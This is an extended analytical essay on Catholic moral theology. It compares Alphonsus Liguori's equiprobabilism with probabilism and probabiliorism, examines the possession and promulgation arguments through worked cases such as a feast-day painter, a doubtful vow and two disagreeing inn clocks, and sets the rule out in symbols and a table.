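The Redemptorist Wouters developed Alphonsus's reason about truth into an argument against probabilism. He argued that everyone must seriously try to act in line with what is objectively right, and that a person who follows the less probable opinion for liberty does not try. According to Harty's article at Catholic Answers, the Jesuit Lehmkuhl answered that this argument must be wrong because it leads to rigorism, which the Church had condemned. The only effective way to keep one's actions in line with the law, he said, is to follow the safe opinion until the opinion for liberty becomes morally certain. He held that people need conform to objective morality only as far as they know it with moral certainty.

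The objection succeeds if Wouters's duty is to prevent breaches of the law, since only the safe opinion always prevents them. An equiprobabilist can reply that the duty is to act on one's best judgement of what is right. These duties lead to different actions when the evidence favours liberty. If the painter's arguments weighed 25 for the law and 75 for liberty, she would leave the picture unfinished under the first duty but paint under the second. Alphonsus lets her paint, so his system does not treat safety as the aim.

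This reply keeps Wouters clear of tutiorism but brings him close to probabiliorism. At 55 to 45, the painter's best judgement, however weak, favours the law, so a duty to follow the better-supported opinion would seem to forbid painting. Wouters has to add that an excess of 10 is too small or too uncertain to win assent, and so does not amount to a judgement. Lehmkuhl's own standard does not exclude Alphonsus's position either. An equiprobabilist can agree that people must follow the law only as far as they know it with moral certainty, and then claim that a notable excess gives such certainty in the broad sense. The remaining disagreement is over how much certainty an obligation requires.

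### Whether ordinary people can rank opinions

Many probabilists thought equiprobabilism failed in practice. They argued that a moral system has to be usable by everyone and that ordinary people cannot tell which of two solidly probable opinions is more probable. They recommended their own system because it requires a person to establish only that the opinion for liberty is solidly probable.

Equiprobabilists answered that they did not ask people to grade every opinion. According to Harty at Catholic Answers, they required obedience to the law only if due investigation showed that the opinion for liberty was notably and certainly less probable, and experts had often already done the investigation. Aertnys lets only people with great knowledge and experience of moral questions judge the reasons themselves, because a clever person with little training will often find something obvious that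 experts know to be false. He lets a moderately learned priest judge by authority, provided the priest understands the question and consults recent authors of recognised standing, since many older opinions have lost their probability. He has everyone else take advice, as in any other doubt.

A priest who uses Alphonsus's own books mostly has to interpret his verdicts. Aertnys explains that when Alphonsus calls an opinion "truer" or "much more probable", he does not regard the opposite one as solidly probable, even if he never expressly rejects it. Aertnys also says that when Alphonsus reports that certain authors call something probably lawful, he is usually only repeating their judgement.

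The reply is a strong answer to the claim that the system is unusable. A painter who asks her confessor does not have to rank anything, and probabilism also requires somebody to decide which opinions are solidly probable. A confessor who cannot tell which side is stronger does not have to keep trying until he can. Aertnys holds that nobody has to adopt an opinion as more probable while he has even a slight doubt that it is. The two sides then count as nearly equal, and the confessor decides by possession.

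The reply is weaker against Alphonsus's own remark about Franciscans and Dominicans. If the learned find opinions more probable because their school teaches them, an expert may honestly report a notable excess of probability that an expert from another school would not see. Ordinary people who rely on him will share his mistake. Requiring the excess to be certain protects them from an expert who has doubts, but not from one whose confidence comes from his school.

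## Doubt whether a law exists, where liberty has possession

When neither opinion is notably stronger, Alphonsus looks at what the doubt is about. If a person doubts whether a law exists, or whether it covers her case, he lets her follow the opinion that favours liberty, as he does the painter on the feast day.

Probabilists agree, since they would let her paint even on weaker grounds. According to Harty's article on New Advent, nearly all theologians accepted this ruling by 1911, and equiprobabilists cited that agreement when they called their system certain in practice. Stricter writers disagreed and thought that a person with equal arguments for each view had to take the safe side.

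Equiprobabilists defend the ruling with two maxims, that a doubtful law does not bind and that the possessor is in the better position. The first depends on how a law comes to oblige anyone, and the second on whether the person was free before the law existed.

### A law that has not reached the person

Catholic theologians hold that a law does not oblige anyone until it is promulgated, or made known. If a king signs a decree and locks it in a drawer, his subjects have no duty to obey it. The argument for the painter extends this to a law whose existence she cannot confirm. A law obliges her only if she knows of it, and she does not know of it if the arguments for its existence are no stronger than the arguments against. The law therefore does not oblige her, even if it exists.

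For the first step, theologians cite Aquinas, who writes in *De veritate* that a precept binds a person only through knowledge of it. He compares a ruler's command, which reaches a person when she learns of it, to physical force, which cannot move an object without touching it. Aquinas adds that someone who does not know God's precept must still obey it if he had a duty to know it. The painter therefore cannot free herself by refusing to ask, and she must inquire before she can use the argument.

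The second step is harder, because the painter does know that learned people have good reasons for thinking the law covers painting. Probabilists replied that knowledge implies certainty, so good reasons are not enough. But on that reading she is also free when the arguments weigh 75 to 25 for the law, which Alphonsus denies. He has to say that notably stronger arguments give her knowledge in the broad sense and that balanced arguments do not. Aquinas's sentence supports the ruling on balanced arguments under either reading, but it does not help Alphonsus against the probabilists.

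Lehmkuhl used promulgation to defend probabilism. He argued that if there is a solidly probable opinion for liberty, the legislator has not made his mind sufficiently clear, and so there is no obligation. Equiprobabilists answered that in such a case it is only *probable* that the law has not been sufficiently promulgated. They accused him of assuming the answer to the question in dispute, which is whether such a law obliges.

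The same reply threatens their own ruling. When the arguments weigh 50 to 50, it is only probable that the legislator failed to make the law known. An equiprobabilist can answer by distinguishing whether the law was published from whether it reached the painter. She cannot tell whether the Church forbids painting, but she can tell that she lacks enough evidence to accept that it does. If a law reaches a person only when she has enough evidence to accept it, she can be certain that this one has not reached her. Alphonsus would say that she does have enough evidence when the arguments weigh 75 to 25 in the law's favour.

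Equiprobabilists had another objection to Lehmkuhl, for which Harty refers to McDonald's *The Principles of Moral Science*. If the painter paints and the law did forbid it, theologians say that she commits a material sin. But nobody can break an unpromulgated law, even materially, because it does not yet bind. The objection also counts against the equiprobabilists' ruling on balanced doubts, and the same distinction answers it. A published law can be in force for a community and still not oblige a member who has been unable to learn of it. She then breaks a real law without failing in a duty. With this answer, the argument shows only that she has no obligation, and leaves open whether there is a law.

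Probabilists argued similarly from invincible ignorance, which a person cannot overcome with reasonable effort. Wouters replied that a person is not invincibly ignorant of a law when the opinion for it is more probable, because prudence then requires her to accept that opinion. When the opinions are balanced, prudence does not require her to accept either one, so an equiprobabilist can use the probabilists' argument unchanged.

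The appeal to promulgation predates Alphonsus's system. In 1709 Henricus de Sancto Ignatio devoted a chapter of *Ethica Amoris* to arguing that a person in equal doubt may not act on the pretext that the law, if there is one, was insufficiently promulgated.

### What possession adds

The second defence starts from the freedom people had to paint on a given feast before the Church forbade servile work on that day. Anyone who says that the Church has taken this freedom away is in the position of a claimant, and his arguments are no better than those against him, so the painter keeps that freedom.

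Harty mentions two Church Fathers whose remarks give some support to this view. Gregory of Nazianzus was arguing with a Novatian, a member of a rigorist sect that condemned second marriages. He told his opponent to prove them unlawful or stop condemning them, and said that leniency should prevail if the matter was doubtful. That is close to putting the burden of proof on the law's side. The second example is weaker. Harty credits Augustine with the view that marriage to unbelievers was not unlawful because the New Testament did not clearly condemn it, but in the Latin that Harty quotes, Augustine seems mainly to explain why people had thought such marriages lawful or had left the question open. Neither Father discusses how strong the opposing arguments must be.

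Possession adds little in the painter's case, because the arguments from possession and promulgation both start from the failure to show that the law exists, and both conclude that she may paint. Possession isn't even needed to explain why Alphonsus treats doubt about whether a law exists differently from doubt about whether it has ended. A law that may have ended has certainly reached the person, so she cannot use the promulgation argument to escape it.

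The possession rule does help against the view that a person in doubt should give up her freedom to be safe, because it gives a reason for putting the burden of proof on those who hold that view. It is also the better argument when the doubt concerns something she herself may have done.

### A vow that was perhaps never made

A mother remembers that when her son was ill she thought of giving up wine for life if he recovered. He has recovered, but she cannot remember whether she promised this to God or only considered it. Merely considering it would not oblige her.

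She first has to try to find out whether she made the vow. She asks her sister, looks through her letters from that month and thinks about how she usually makes promises. She remembers kneeling and using solemn words, but she also remembers deciding to consult her confessor before promising anything, and she never consulted him. If the reasons on each side are about equally strong, liberty has possession, because she was certainly free to drink wine before the illness, and she may drink it. If she later finds a letter in which she told a friend that she had made the vow, the evidence will notably favour the vow and she will have to keep it. The earlier ruling did not cancel any vow, since it only covered what she could do while she was unable to tell.

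The promulgation argument fits this case badly. The mother knows the law that people must keep their vows. She is unsure about a fact in her own past, not about anything a legislator failed to tell her. Aquinas's remark about knowledge could cover the case, since a promise she does not know about cannot guide her. But if a woman certainly made a vow and then forgot it completely, most people would say that her forgetting excuses her only until she remembers it, not that the vow had never reached her. Possession applies more directly, because the mother needs to know only her position before the supposed promise, which she does.

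The mother may be withholding something she owes God, but the debt itself is in doubt, as when a creditor has not yet proved that he lent anything. Her case therefore differs from that of a debtor who certainly owed money and was unsure whether he had paid, from whom moralists did require at least a partial payment. The ruling also has a practical reason, since if doubtful vows were binding, anxious people would acquire new duties simply by worrying that they had promised something.

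The case is harder if she is sure that she made a vow but cannot remember whether it was for a year or for life. After a year, she could describe her doubt as whether she ever promised anything about the later years, in which case liberty has possession, or as whether her vow has ended, in which case the vow has possession. The first description seems better. She was never certain that she had promised more than one year, so the vow never had possession of the later years.

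### Patuzzi's objection from the eternal law

Giovanni Vincenzo Patuzzi, a Dominican probabiliorist who wrote against Alphonsus in the 1760s, attacked the assumption that liberty came first. In Catholic theology the eternal law is God's plan for governing everything he creates, and the natural law is the part of it that people can know by reason. The eternal law has no beginning and every human being does, so nobody was ever free before the law existed. Patuzzi concluded that the law is always in possession, and that a person who finds the arguments for and against a law equally strong must obey it.

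The objection is weak against enacted laws, which begin at a particular time. God may have willed from eternity that people should obey their lawful superiors, but the painter has nothing to obey until a superior commands something. There was a time when the Church had not forbidden servile work on this feast, and people were free to work on it then.

This difficulty is more serious for the natural law. Suppose a man asks his neighbour whether her friend is in debt. To protect her friend, she considers a reply that is true in one sense but that he will understand in another. The natural law forbids lying, but theologians disagreed about whether such a reply is a lie, and she finds the arguments equal. If the natural law forbids the reply, it did so before she was born, so she cannot point to a time when she was free to give it.

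Alphonsus had two answers. First, he argued that liberty comes before law in the order of reason, even though God's plan is eternal, because God considers human beings first as free and then as subject to laws that suit them. He found support in Ecclesiasticus, where God makes man, leaves him in the hand of his own counsel and then adds commandments. Second, he argued that a law can exist from eternity but oblige each person only when she comes to know it. Aquinas had similarly distinguished God's eternal promulgation of the eternal law from its reception by creatures, which cannot be eternal.

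The first answer is weak. A farmer has possession of a field because she was working it before anyone sued her, but the woman with the prying neighbour never had a period of undisputed freedom to mislead people with true words. An order among God's thoughts does not give her such a period. Patuzzi could also accept the verse from Ecclesiasticus and hold that the commandments God added included a ban on misleading replies.

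Probabilists also argued that liberty comes before law, because there can be no law without a free subject to obey it. They concluded that liberty is always in possession, even when a law may have ended. Alphonsus rejected this conclusion, and he can resist it because someone who held a thing first may later lose it. Once a law has certainly bound a person, the law, rather than her liberty, has possession.

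Patuzzi's own argument has a gap, however. The eternal law as a whole existed before the woman did, but her doubt is whether it forbids this kind of reply. If it does not, it never had possession here. Patuzzi can give possession to the law, and Alphonsus to liberty, only by assuming an answer to that doubt. Possession is therefore in doubt too, and cannot settle the matter. For the natural law, Alphonsus has to rely on his second answer, which repeats the promulgation argument.

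### Whether promulgation works for the natural law

The natural law poses a difficulty because it needs no decree. Theologians hold that God promulgates it by giving people the reason with which to know it, so Patuzzi's side could say that everyone has already received it. That is plausible for basic principles, such as that lying is wrong. But deciding whether an ambiguous reply is a lie takes several further steps, and careful people reach opposite answers. Someone who honestly finds the arguments equal has not come to know the prohibition through reason.

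Probabilists held that God is no stricter a legislator than his Church, and concluded that a doubtful law, whether God's or the Church's, leaves a person free. They cited another of Boniface's rules, rule 57, under which a law should be interpreted against whoever could have stated it more plainly. The rule makes sense when a bishop drafts a decree carelessly, but it is less convincing for the natural law, where doubt usually comes from people's reasoning about a difficult case.

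The larger difficulty is what the natural law is. In his treatise on laws, Suárez describes two opposed views. Gregory of Rimini, a fourteenth-century theologian, held that the law would be the same even if God did not exist, as long as people had the same dictate of right reason, for example that lying is bad. On this view, the natural law indicates a badness already in the act. On the opposite view, it consists entirely in God's commands and prohibitions, which come from his will as governor of nature.

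Alphonsus's second answer is strong on the view that natural law is command, because people do not owe obedience to a command they have been unable to learn of. It is much weaker on Gregory's view. If a misleading reply is bad in itself, it is bad even if the woman cannot know this. Her ignorance would excuse her without making the reply good. Alphonsus could answer that he needs to show only that she can act without guilt. But she is asking before she acts, and she knows that the reply may be wrong in itself.

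### Grisez's division between enacted rules and moral norms

Germain Grisez, an American Catholic philosopher, treats the two kinds of law differently in *Christian Moral Principles* (1983). He recommends equiprobabilism by name for doubts about positive law, meaning rules that an authority has enacted. In his view, such a rule binds if most expert opinion holds that it does, but not if opinion is evenly divided or mostly favours liberty. His version is simpler than Alphonsus's because it leaves out the possession rule and requires only a discernible preponderance of opinion, where Alphonsus requires a notable one.

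When a moral norm is in doubt, Grisez asks which judgement is more likely to be true. He thinks the older moralists went wrong by treating moral norms as if someone had enacted them. In his account, they saw the Church's teaching authority as a government that set the limits of people's liberty, and theologians as appeal judges whose opinions had the force of legal decisions. On this view, people were free to do as they pleased in anything the moral law did not cover.

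Grisez argues that a mature and good person has no such free area, because every choice she makes matters morally. If she decides that one norm does not apply, other responsibilities still guide her. He gives the example of a person who rightly concludes that taking a certain job would not be wrong. She then takes it to support herself and others, because the work is worth doing, or for some other upright reason, and not merely because nothing forbids it.

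If the arguments are equal, Alphonsus lets the woman with the prying neighbour give the ambiguous reply, but Grisez would also have her ask why she wants to give it. Protecting her friend is a good reason, but enjoying the neighbour's confusion is not. Grisez is close to compensationism here, though he does not ask her to measure the benefit against the risk of doing wrong.

A defender of Alphonsus can reply that liberty means only the absence of the particular obligation in doubt, and that the woman still has all her other duties, including charity towards her neighbour. If so, the two disagree less than Grisez suggests. They still differ when the arguments favour the prohibition by 55 to 45. Someone who looks for the more likely truth then has a reason to keep silent, while Alphonsus would say that people cannot judge so small a difference reliably.

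Grisez also admits that probabilism was the more reasonable answer to its defenders' question, which was what a system of law requires of people who want to obey it. One can nearly always find an expert who thinks an obligation exists. Without a rule that expert opinion alone does not oblige, he argues, Catholics would have been either paralysed by doubt or suffocated by restrictive norms. This defence also covers much of what Alphonsus wanted from his own system, since he wrote for confessors, who had to decide what they could require of a penitent.

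## Doubt whether a law has ended, where the law has possession

Alphonsus's third proposition holds that someone who was certainly bound by a law must go on observing it when it is doubtful whether the law has ended and the opinions are equally or almost equally probable. By the same reasoning, the mother who cannot remember making a vow keeps her freedom, because she certainly had it before her son fell ill. Connell includes under this rule doubts about whether a person has fulfilled a law that certainly existed or has received a dispensation from it. Doubts about whether a legislator has repealed a law, or whether it has expired, belong here too.

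The burden of proof now lies on the person who claims to be free. According to Harty's article on New Advent, the law continues to bind until liberty is more probable. The difference must again be notable, so she is still bound if the arguments weigh 55 to 45 in favour of release, but free if they weigh 75 to 25.

### Two clocks at an inn

The law against eating meat on Fridays runs from midnight to midnight. A traveller is eating mutton at an inn late on a Thursday. One clock shows five to twelve and another shows five past, and nobody can tell him which is right, so he doubts whether the abstinence has begun. He may finish the mutton because he was certainly free an hour ago.

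The next night he comes in hungry at the same hour, and the clocks still disagree by ten minutes. He now doubts whether the abstinence is over. An hour ago he was certainly bound, so he must not eat the meat until both clocks have passed midnight. His evidence about the time is as good and as evenly balanced as it was the night before, but the ruling is the opposite.

Under both rulings, however, he acts as though midnight has not yet come, and he remains free or bound as he certainly was before the doubt arose. A probabilist would let him eat on both nights, because probabilists accept a solidly probable opinion about the time whether it means that the law has not begun or that it has ended.

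Probabilists therefore need a separate rule to stop a priest from treating Friday as over when he wants to eat meat and as not yet over when he wants to put off his prayers. Alphonsus's third proposition already prevents this. Abstinence and the prayers both certainly bound the priest during the evening, so if the doubt is balanced, both still bind him, and he must abstain from meat and say the prayers at once.

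### A man who does not know his age

Moralists of Alphonsus's time generally held that the duty to fast began at twenty-one and ended at sixty. Suppose a fire destroyed the baptismal register in a man's parish. His aunt says he was born in the year of an earthquake, his godmother says it was the year after, and he has equal reason to trust each.

When he is twenty-one by his aunt's count, he is twenty by his godmother's. He need not fast, because he was certainly too young to be bound the year before. Thirty-nine years later, he is sixty by his aunt's count and fifty-nine by his godmother's. He must fast, because he was certainly bound the year before. He was free to go by his godmother's date as a young man but is obliged to go by it as an old man.

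A probabilist could let him follow his godmother at the first date and his aunt at the second, and so skip the fast in both years. If his aunt is right, he broke the law as a young man, and if his godmother is right, he breaks it as an old one. One of them is right, so he is certain to break it once, though without guilt. The probabilists' ban on combining opposite opinions does not apply here because, according to Harty, it concerns opinions used on the same occasion. Under Alphonsus's rule, he breaks the law only if his aunt is right.

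This counts modestly in Alphonsus's favour. The case shows that his rule treats one uncertain fact the same way throughout a person's life, while a probabilist may rely on one date for one exemption and another for the next. But the man cannot undo the earlier breach by fasting now, and a probabilist can say that each decision was reasonable when the man made it.

### Promises kept and sins confessed

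A man vowed to attend ten Masses in thanksgiving for a safe voyage. Some months later he is sure that he has attended nine, but has equal reasons to think that he did and did not attend a tenth. The vow certainly covered ten Masses, so he must go to one more. In the earlier case, where the man doubted whether he had made a vow at all, he was not bound because it was not certain that he had promised anything.

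The ruling reverses if he doubts what he promised rather than what he did. Suppose he is certain of having attended nine Masses but cannot remember whether he promised nine or ten. As before, he may owe one more, but he was never certain that he owed a tenth, so he is free of that obligation.

A similar distinction applies to confession. Catholics must confess every grave sin they can remember. If a woman certainly committed one, and the evidence is equally strong on both sides about whether she has already confessed it, the third proposition requires her to confess it. If she doubts whether she committed it, the duty to confess it never certainly bound her, and liberty has possession. She has to weigh the evidence before applying either ruling. If she remembers preparing carefully for confession soon after the sin, and remembers no reason for leaving it out, she has notably better grounds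 for thinking she confessed it, and the third proposition no longer requires her to do so.

Such rulings bear hardest on scrupulous people, who see sin where there is none and doubt whether they have ever done anything properly. Such a person may confess the same sin five times and still doubt whether she was clear enough, and the law would have possession each time. Scrupulous Anonymous' *Conscience St Alphonsus on Scruples* (2019), adapted from Gallagher's translation, reports Alphonsus as holding that scruples cloud the mind so that it cannot think properly, and that this illness can give rise to a legitimate doubt, one that justifies not applying a norm. If so, the scrupulous woman's doubt excuses her when the same doubt in a calmer person would not. She needs that exception because she could never collect enough evidence to satisfy herself.

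### Why a doubtful law can go on binding

On the second night, the traveller could object that the law against meat has become doubtful, and that a doubtful law does not bind. Alphonsus accepted this maxim but, according to Mausbach in *Catholic Moral Teaching*, restricted it to cases of genuine doubt. The restriction excludes cases in which the arguments for the law are notably stronger. It does not answer the traveller's objection, because the doubt between two equally good clocks is genuine.

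He cannot use the argument from promulgation, as the painter could, because the law against meat on Fridays reached him long ago and he knew at supper time that it bound him that day. This does not prove that he is still bound, since he might have another reason to think he is free.

The positive argument is the possession rule, and its strength depends on what the law would lose. The rule protects a farmer from losing her field on a mere suspicion. In the case of the ten Masses, God stands to lose what the man promised him and may not have given. It is harder to say who loses if the traveller eats mutton a few minutes early. The best candidate is the legislator, who has a claim to obedience, and Soto did treat a king as possessing his soldiers' obedience. But someone who thinks the burden of proof exists to protect people from unjustified demands will see no reason to use it to protect the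 legislator's demand.

Another reason for putting the burden on the person, even if the law is not treated as an owner, is that she could usually have prevented the doubt. The man could have kept a tally of his Masses, and someone who receives a dispensation can ask for it in writing. If doubt about fulfilment released people, those who kept no count would be free sooner than those who did. When the doubt is whether a law exists, the legislator could usually have prevented it by speaking more clearly, so the burden falls on him. This explains much of the difference between Alphonsus's second and third propositions.

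That explanation is incomplete. The traveller did not cause the clocks to disagree. If a bishop issues a new decree that may or may not replace an old fast, the bishop caused the doubt. Under Rule 57 in Boniface's collection, a law is interpreted against whoever could have stated it more plainly, so the people would be free of the fast, but under the third proposition they must keep it. The same *Conscience St Alphonsus on Scruples* lists a norm that a legislator has abrogated, alongside one that he never properly promulgated, as grounds for legitimate doubt. An equiprobabilist has to take this to mean a norm that has certainly or very probably lost its force, because if a balanced doubt about repeal were enough, the third proposition would not cover repeals.

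### Whether liberty always has possession

Probabilists accepted the possession rule but rejected the third proposition, arguing that liberty is always in possession because every law presupposes a free subject. On this view, the traveller may eat on both nights.

The argument uses "liberty" in two senses. The liberty that a law presupposes is the power to choose, while the liberty at stake in a doubt is freedom from a particular obligation. Everybody agrees that the traveller is bound at eight o'clock on Friday evening, when he is able to order mutton but may not. He always has the power to choose, so having it cannot show that he is free from the obligation.

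A probabilist can restate the point without this confusion. People are free wherever no law binds them, and a law takes away part of that freedom for a time. When the law ends, the freedom returns to them without their needing a new title to it. On this view, liberty's claim is like an owner's claim to a field, and the law's claim is like a tenant's.

The comparison is good, but it seems to support Alphonsus. Suppose an owner certainly let a field, and nobody can now establish whether the lease has run out. The tenant is working the field, and the owner is asserting a change to an arrangement that everybody admits. The owner has to prove that the lease is over, on the principle that Bartoccetti applied to the debtor who says he has already paid. The field will eventually return to the owner, but that does not show that it has already returned. Coming first is therefore not enough to give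 liberty possession for ever.

The failure of this reply does not prove the third proposition. A probabilist can stop appealing to possession, as Vázquez wanted moralists to do outside matters of justice, and argue only that nobody should have to bear an obligation that may well be over. Alphonsus answers that an obligation needs less certainty to continue than to begin, while the probabilist holds that it needs the same certainty for both.

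### One doubt under two descriptions

The third proposition also requires a way to distinguish between doubting whether one has been released from a law and doubting whether the law applies. Connell treats doubt about whether a law extends to a particular case as doubt about the law's existence, which leaves the person free. On Friday night the traveller could therefore ask whether the law against meat extends to the present minute. His two clocks and his doubt are the same, but describing the doubt this way gives liberty possession. The man who may be fifty-nine or sixty can likewise ask whether the law of fasting extends to someone of his age.

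If everyone may do this, the third proposition applies to no cases, because any law that might have ended might not cover the present moment. Equiprobabilists would then have to allow liberty in every balanced doubt, as probabilists do.

Stricter writers can redescribe a doubt in the law's favour. The painter doubts whether the ban on servile work covers painting. Someone could say that she is certainly bound to keep the feast holy and doubts only whether painters are exempt from part of that duty. The law then has possession, and she must stop painting. Patuzzi's argument that the eternal law came before every human being works in much the same way, because it places a doubtful prohibition inside a larger law that is certain.

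The traveller's redescription fails because possession continues over time. A farmer possesses her field today partly because she held it yesterday and nobody has since taken it from her. If a judge treated each minute as a separate case, nobody would possess anything at the start of the next minute, and rule 65 could not help anyone. Anyone who appeals to the rule accepts this continuity, so the traveller cannot rely on it for his liberty while dividing the Friday law into minutes so that the law never has possession.

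This argument rules out dividing the law into minutes, but it does not determine how large the continuing thing is. The law of fasting has bound the old man for thirty-nine years, yet each fast day also brings its own duty, and today's duty never bound him before today. The law has possession if we treat it as one continuing thing, but liberty has possession if we treat each day's fast as a new precept. The first view is more natural, since people speak of being subject to the law of fasting between certain ages, but the possession rule does not require it.

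### A test for describing the doubt

A workable test is whether the doubt would remain if the person knew exactly what the law or promise required when it was made. The traveller knows that abstinence ends at midnight but not whether midnight has passed, and the old man knows that the duty to fast ends at sixty but not whether he is sixty. In such cases the person knows the terms but not whether the event that ends the obligation has happened, so the law has possession. The man who cannot recall whether he promised nine Masses or ten would have no doubt if he knew the terms. His doubt, like the painter's, is about how far the obligation ever extended, so liberty has possession.

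The test agrees with Connell's lists, which separate doubts about fulfilment and dispensation from doubts about what the law covers. The test makes sense because a law cannot have had possession of anything it never certainly covered.

A vow whose meaning is unclear is a harder case. Suppose a woman certainly vowed to give up wine but doubts whether cooking with it would break her promise. The test treats this as a doubt about the vow's terms, so she may use wine in a sauce. In a chapter of *Ethica Amoris*, Henricus de Sancto Ignatio holds that anyone who doubts whether an act is contrary to a vow must abstain from it. But he also holds there that a person who doubts whether she made a vow must keep it if the probabilities are equal. Since he gives the strict answer for both kinds of doubt, his ruling doesn't help distinguish them.

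The test works less well for the convalescent who doubts whether she must fast. Her doubt is partly about a fact, how weak she is, and partly about how weak a person must be before the law excuses her. Her two priests disagreed about cases like hers, which suggests that the second question is the main difficulty. If so, she doubts how far the law reaches, and the test would let her eat. Aertnys, however, requires her to fast, on the ground that the fast is certain and only the excuse is in doubt.

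Her last certain position does not support him either. If a high fever certainly excused her last week, her excuse came before the doubt. She could say that the excuse has possession, and that anyone who wants her to fast must show that she has recovered. An equiprobabilist could reply that she was certainly bound before the fever, but then he is choosing how far back to look.

The best defence of Aertnys's ruling is that a general rule applies to everyone until a person establishes that she is an exception. Many legal systems work this way, and the principle makes sense in a community where most people are healthy. But it is additional to the possession rule, and someone who uses it to decide whether law or liberty has possession has settled the case before applying that rule.

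When two descriptions fit equally well and no such principle decides between them, possession is in doubt, the situation Beati raised. The convalescent then needs some other reflex principle. A probabilist would offer her the maxim that a doubtful law does not bind. An equiprobabilist who thinks she knows the law of fasting well enough cannot offer it, and without it she must take the safer side. She would then have to fast, as Aertnys says, but only because nothing had resolved her practical doubt.

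## The full procedure and where its answers differ from probabilism

A confessor who follows Alphonsus has to take the parts of the method in a certain order. Possession matters only if the arguments are close, so he must weigh them before he asks whether law or liberty has it. Weighing them is no use if more than the lawfulness of an act is at stake, so he has to check that earlier still. A person in doubt therefore takes five steps:

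1. She inquires, looking at the arguments on both sides and consulting whatever authorities she can reach. If this settles the question, she acts on the answer and stops.
2. She checks that the only question is whether the act is lawful. If a sacrament might be invalid, if she might fail to secure an end that she must secure, or if another person has an established right, she needs other rules.
3. She weighs the arguments that remain. If one side is notably stronger, she follows it, whichever side it is.
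4. If neither is notably stronger, she classifies the doubt by asking whether it would remain if she knew exactly what the law or promise originally required. If it would, she doubts whether the obligation has ended. If it would not, she doubts whether it ever covered her case.
5. She applies the possession rule. An obligation that certainly bound her still binds, and otherwise she is free. If she cannot tell which side has possession, she needs another reflex principle, and if she finds none she takes the safer side.

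Suppose a schoolmaster vowed to walk to a distant shrine and later asked his bishop to dispense him, but no letter came. One of the bishop's clerks remembers the bishop agreeing, and another remembers him refusing. The schoolmaster cannot find out which is right, because the bishop has died and a flood has ruined the register. He promised the walk to God alone, so nobody else has a claim to it. The clerks are equally reliable, so neither side is notably stronger. He is sure of the vow's terms, so his doubt is about whether it has ended, and he must walk. If a friend then tells him that she saw the signed dispensation, the evidence for his release becomes notably stronger, and he may stay at home without classifying the doubt.

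People can therefore argue over how to describe a doubt, as the convalescent and her confessor might, only when the arguments are nearly balanced.

### The rule in symbols

Let *d* be the weight of the arguments for the law minus the weight of those for liberty, and let *m* be the smallest lead that counts as notable.

- If *d* is *m* or more, the law binds.
- If *d* is −*m* or less, the person is free.
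- If *d* lies between −*m* and *m*, she is free in an existence doubt and bound in a cessation doubt.

If a law has never certainly bound a person, it binds only when the arguments for it outweigh those for liberty by a margin *m*. If it certainly did bind her, it stops binding only when the arguments for liberty outweigh those for the law by *m*. If the weights add up to 100 and *m* is 20, a law whose existence is in doubt binds at 60 to 40 in its favour, and a law whose cessation is in doubt stops binding at 40 to 60.

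The larger *m* is, the more possession matters. If *m* is close to zero, possession decides only ties, and an equiprobabilist differs from a probabiliorist only when the arguments about a law's existence are exactly equal. If *m* is very large, the arguments hardly matter, and people remain as free or as bound as they were. Alphonsus gave no figure. Aertnys reads his letter about a single degree of greater probability as setting *m* at the weight that would make an opinion probable by itself.

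### Five balances of argument

In the table, *m* is 20, and any opinion with a weight of at least 20 counts as solidly probable. Probabiliorists and probabilists apply the same rule to both kinds of doubt, so each has one column. A dagger marks every cell where an equiprobabilist and a probabilist disagree.

| Law : liberty | Probabiliorism, both doubts | Equiprobabilism, existence doubt | Equiprobabilism, cessation doubt | Probabilism, both doubts |
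|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 : 25 | bound | bound † | bound † | free |
| 55 : 45 | bound | free | bound † | free |
| 50 : 50 | bound | free | bound † | free |
| 45 : 55 | free | free | bound † | free |
| 25 : 75 | free | free | free | free |

Equiprobabilism falls between probabilism and probabiliorism only in doubts about whether a law exists, despite its reputation as the middle way. In doubts about whether a law has ceased, it is never milder than probabiliorism, and it is stricter when the probabilities are 45% for the law and 55% for liberty.

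That last result depends on how the rule is worded. Connell requires the opinion for liberty to be notably more probable. In Harty's article on New Advent, the law holds until a stronger probability for liberty displaces it, which could mean any lead at all. On that reading, the schoolmaster could stay at home at 45 to 55, and equiprobabilists and probabilists would disagree in four cells instead of five. Some probabiliorists also required a large lead for liberty, and they would have agreed with Connell's version throughout the cessation column.

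### When the law is notably stronger

At 75 to 25 in favour of the law, an equiprobabilist holds that the law binds in both kinds of doubt. A probabilist holds that it binds in neither, provided the opinion for liberty remains solidly probable with so much against it.

Let *p* be the least weight, out of 100, that makes an opinion solidly probable. In an existence doubt, a probabilist lets people act on an opinion for liberty that weighs at least *p*, while an equiprobabilist requires it to weigh more than (100 − *m*)/2. They disagree when its weight falls between these two figures. If *p* and *m* are both 20, they disagree when the opinion for liberty weighs from 20 to 40.

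On Aertnys's reading of the letter, *p* and *m* are the same quantity, so a stricter standard of probability raises both and narrows the gap from both ends. If both are 30, the gap runs only from 70 against 30 to 65 against 35. If both are a third of the total weight, it closes. The gap also closes if probabilists concede that an opinion loses its solid probability as soon as the opposite one is notably stronger, because *p* then rises to the equiprobabilists' line, wherever that is.

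Probabilists reject this in theory, since they think an argument can still be good when the opposing one is better. In practice, many seem to have come close to accepting it. Harty reports on New Advent that the moral theologies of moderate probabilists and equiprobabilists show little practical difference on whether a law exists. He lists no cases, so this is an informed impression. It is plausible because the probabilists he describes required reasons that could convince many prudent people, and few prudent people accept the plainly weaker side of a question.

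The gap is harder to close when people judge an opinion by the theologians who support it. If five or six theologians make an opinion solidly probable for a probabilist, it remains so even when thirty equally good ones oppose it, whereas an equiprobabilist compares the two groups.

The two systems agree about someone who is sure that the law binds. Harty notes that a probabilist may act on an opinion for liberty even if he thinks the opinion for the law more probable, but not if he is morally certain that the law binds. A painter who has become sure that painting is servile work may not follow a permissive author instead.

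In *Christian Moral Principles*, Grisez denies that an enacted law is truly doubtful when most experts hold that it exists and applies. The probabilists' maxim about doubtful laws then does not apply, which removes the disagreement for enacted laws.

### When a law may have ended

A stricter standard of probability would not make equiprobabilists and probabilists agree in doubts about whether an obligation has ceased. At 50 to 50 the opinions for law and liberty have equal support, so if one is solidly probable, so is the other. At 45 for the law and 55 for liberty, liberty has more. The two schools disagree because equiprobabilists hold that the schoolmaster's vow is in possession, while probabilists hold that his liberty is.

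The practical effect is large, because people often doubt whether they have done something. Suppose a hundred people are each unsure whether they have said a prayer they owe, and half of them have said it. If they all follow Alphonsus, fifty pray needlessly. If they all use the freedom that probabilists allow, fifty prayers go unsaid, though nobody is guilty. Someone concerned mainly with what people owe God will prefer Alphonsus's rule, while someone concerned about anxious people repeating their duties will prefer the probabilists' rule.

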